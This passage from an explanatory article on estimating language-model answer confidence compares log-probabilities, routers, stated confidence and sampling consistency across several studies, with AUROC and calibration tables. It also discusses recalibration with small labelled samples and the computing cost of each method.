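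| Model | Log-probability, MMLU-Pro | Router, MMLU-Pro | Log-probability, TriviaQA | Router, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

The routers and log-probabilities had similar AUROCs on MMLU-Pro. On TriviaQA, which the routers had not been trained on, their AUROCs fell close to chance, while log-probabilities did better than on MMLU-Pro. Nguyen's explanation is that the routers had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question were hard, whereas log-probabilities depend on the answer the model produces. However, the routers were simpler than many in use, and none had been trained on a mixture of datasets.

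These AUROCs support ranking questions within each dataset, but not using one threshold for both. Trivia answers are short and exam responses are often longer, so the same average log-probability may correspond to different accuracies. Corrections for mathematics answers also had this problem and often did harm when researchers moved them from a hard set to an easier one.

The benefit of better sorting was also modest. Nguyen calculated overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions on which the small models were least confident. The right-hand column gives the expected accuracy if it answered the same number of questions chosen at random.

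| Questions passed on | Accuracy, chosen by log-probability | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Most of the improvement came from using a better model, and log-probabilities added 1 to 4 percentage points. One likely reason for the small gain is that questions that are hard for the small model are often hard for the larger one too. Good routing depends on finding questions that only the larger model gets right, but confidence in the small model's answer doesn't estimate whether the larger model would be correct.

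Log-probabilities can also rank answers worse than chance on harder material. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of Nguyen's three models, on 700 questions from seven difficult benchmarks. The average log-probability of the response had an AUROC of only 0.413, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Pooling very different tasks may explain part of this. The model got 53% of the answers right on one benchmark and 2% on another. If responses on the easier benchmark happened to have lower token probabilities, the pooled AUROC could fall below 0.5 even if the ranking within each benchmark was sound. The result still matters for deployment, because a system that receives a mixture of tasks has to rank answers across all of them.

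GPT-4.1's stated probabilities had a similar weakness in the puzzle study. Their AUROC was 0.648 over all 554 placements, but 0.5 (chance level) on 228 placements from the first two puzzles, where accuracy was only 36%.

The cause of the errors also affected whether the model became less confident as its accuracy fell. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points per step, and its stated probabilities spread over more pieces. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, accuracy fell by 12 points per step but the spread barely changed. The model often switched its main guess to a look-alike and remained almost as confident. A correction fitted on puzzles with few look-alikes would therefore leave the model overconfident on puzzles with many.

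### What 100 new labels can repair

A small labelled sample from the new setting can often restore calibration. Hayes and colleagues studied this with Pinocchio, a separate model that reads a question and a response and estimates the chance that the response is correct. Pinocchio doesn't use log-probabilities, but its scores can also lose calibration when the questions change. They trained it on 32,419 responses from seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks.

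The scores still ranked responses well on four open models that Pinocchio wasn't trained on (average AUROC 0.81), but they were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.259). Fitting Platt scaling on 100 labelled responses per model lowered ECE to 0.076, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.058.

The estimates held up less well on new subjects than on new models. When Hayes and colleagues excluded whole domains from training, ECE on those domains was 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 labels from the new domain reduced it to 0.050, but the ranking was still worse than it had been for new models. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on 100 labelled examples, would produce an equally low ECE, since that figure would typically differ from the true accuracy by about 0.04.

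The loss seems to depend on how unfamiliar the material is. When the researchers excluded five benchmarks at a time but kept others from related fields, average AUROC was 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest. They recommend checking a labelled sample from any new setting before relying on the scores. If only the scale has shifted, Platt scaling or isotonic regression is enough, but if the ranking has also worsened, the estimator needs further training. For someone who relies on a model's own log-probabilities, the equivalent of further training is finding a different score.

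### The cost of other scores

Log-probabilities require no extra tokens where the provider returns them with the response. A stated confidence adds a few tokens, or somewhat more if it includes an explanation of the uncertainty. Measuring answer consistency requires several complete responses. Luo and colleagues compared all three on answers from the same Qwen model, which wrote out its reasoning first. The table gives AURC, where lower is better, and accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest scores. Familiar questions resemble the training data, and new questions come from six other datasets.

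| Score | AURC, familiar | AURC, new | Top 10%, familiar | Top 10%, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.47 | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Average log-probability | 0.55 | 0.48 | 56.0% | 49.7% |
| Answer consistency, eight samples | 0.37 | 0.38 | 78.5% | 71.8% |

The model's stated confidence was nearly always near 1, so its ECE is close to its error rate. This suggests that a random order would score roughly 0.57 on the familiar questions and 0.47 on the new ones. Log-probabilities were therefore little better than a random order overall, unlike in Nguyen's results on trivia. They were averaged over the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, which may have weakened the signal. Sampling did far better, but it used eight responses instead of one.

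Sampling isn't always worth the extra computation. Hayes and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 700 difficult questions and drew ten samples for each. Agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.477, where 0.5 is chance, and a related measure of how much the answers varied in meaning scored 0.476. With 40 samples, the second measure scored 0.477. The same procedure reached 0.740 on TriviaQA. Hayes and colleagues attribute the failure on the difficult questions to two familiar limits of sampling: some errors recur in every sample, and long answers are hard to group by meaning.

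Comparing final answers avoids the grouping problem when the answers are letters or numbers. Del and colleagues did this with three reasoning models and also averaged the consistency score with stated confidence. Suppose two samples give the same answer with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. Consistency is 1, average confidence is 0.8, and the combined score is 0.9. If the samples disagree, consistency is 0.5 and only the chosen answer's confidence counts, so a stated confidence of 0.9 gives a combined score of 0.7. The table shows average AUROC.

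| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Consistency, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

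Combining both scores over two samples worked better than using either score alone over eight. Using fewer samples saves a lot of computing, because each contains a full line of reasoning that could be up to 60,000 tokens long. The combination helped most where the two scores differed most in which answers they marked as doubtful, and the exact weight given to each score made little difference. Del and colleagues didn't test log-probabilities, so it isn't known whether adding a log-probability margin to a single response would bring a similar gain with less computing.

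Combining scores can also make the ranking worse. When Nguyen averaged Qwen's log-probability score equally with three other scores, AUROC fell from 0.714 to 0.523. The other three were all much weaker for Qwen but made up three quarters of the average. With a few hundred labels, one could fit the weights instead.

Among methods that need only one response from the model, doubt expressed in words may be the best alternative to log-probabilities. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, scores based on hedging words ranked answers better than token probabilities did. But these scores require a second language model to read each response, and some of their success came from detecting badly formatted answers rather than expressed doubt. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the second model tended to rate those responses, many of which were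 wrong, as uncertain. A system that already rejects badly formatted answers would benefit less from these scores.
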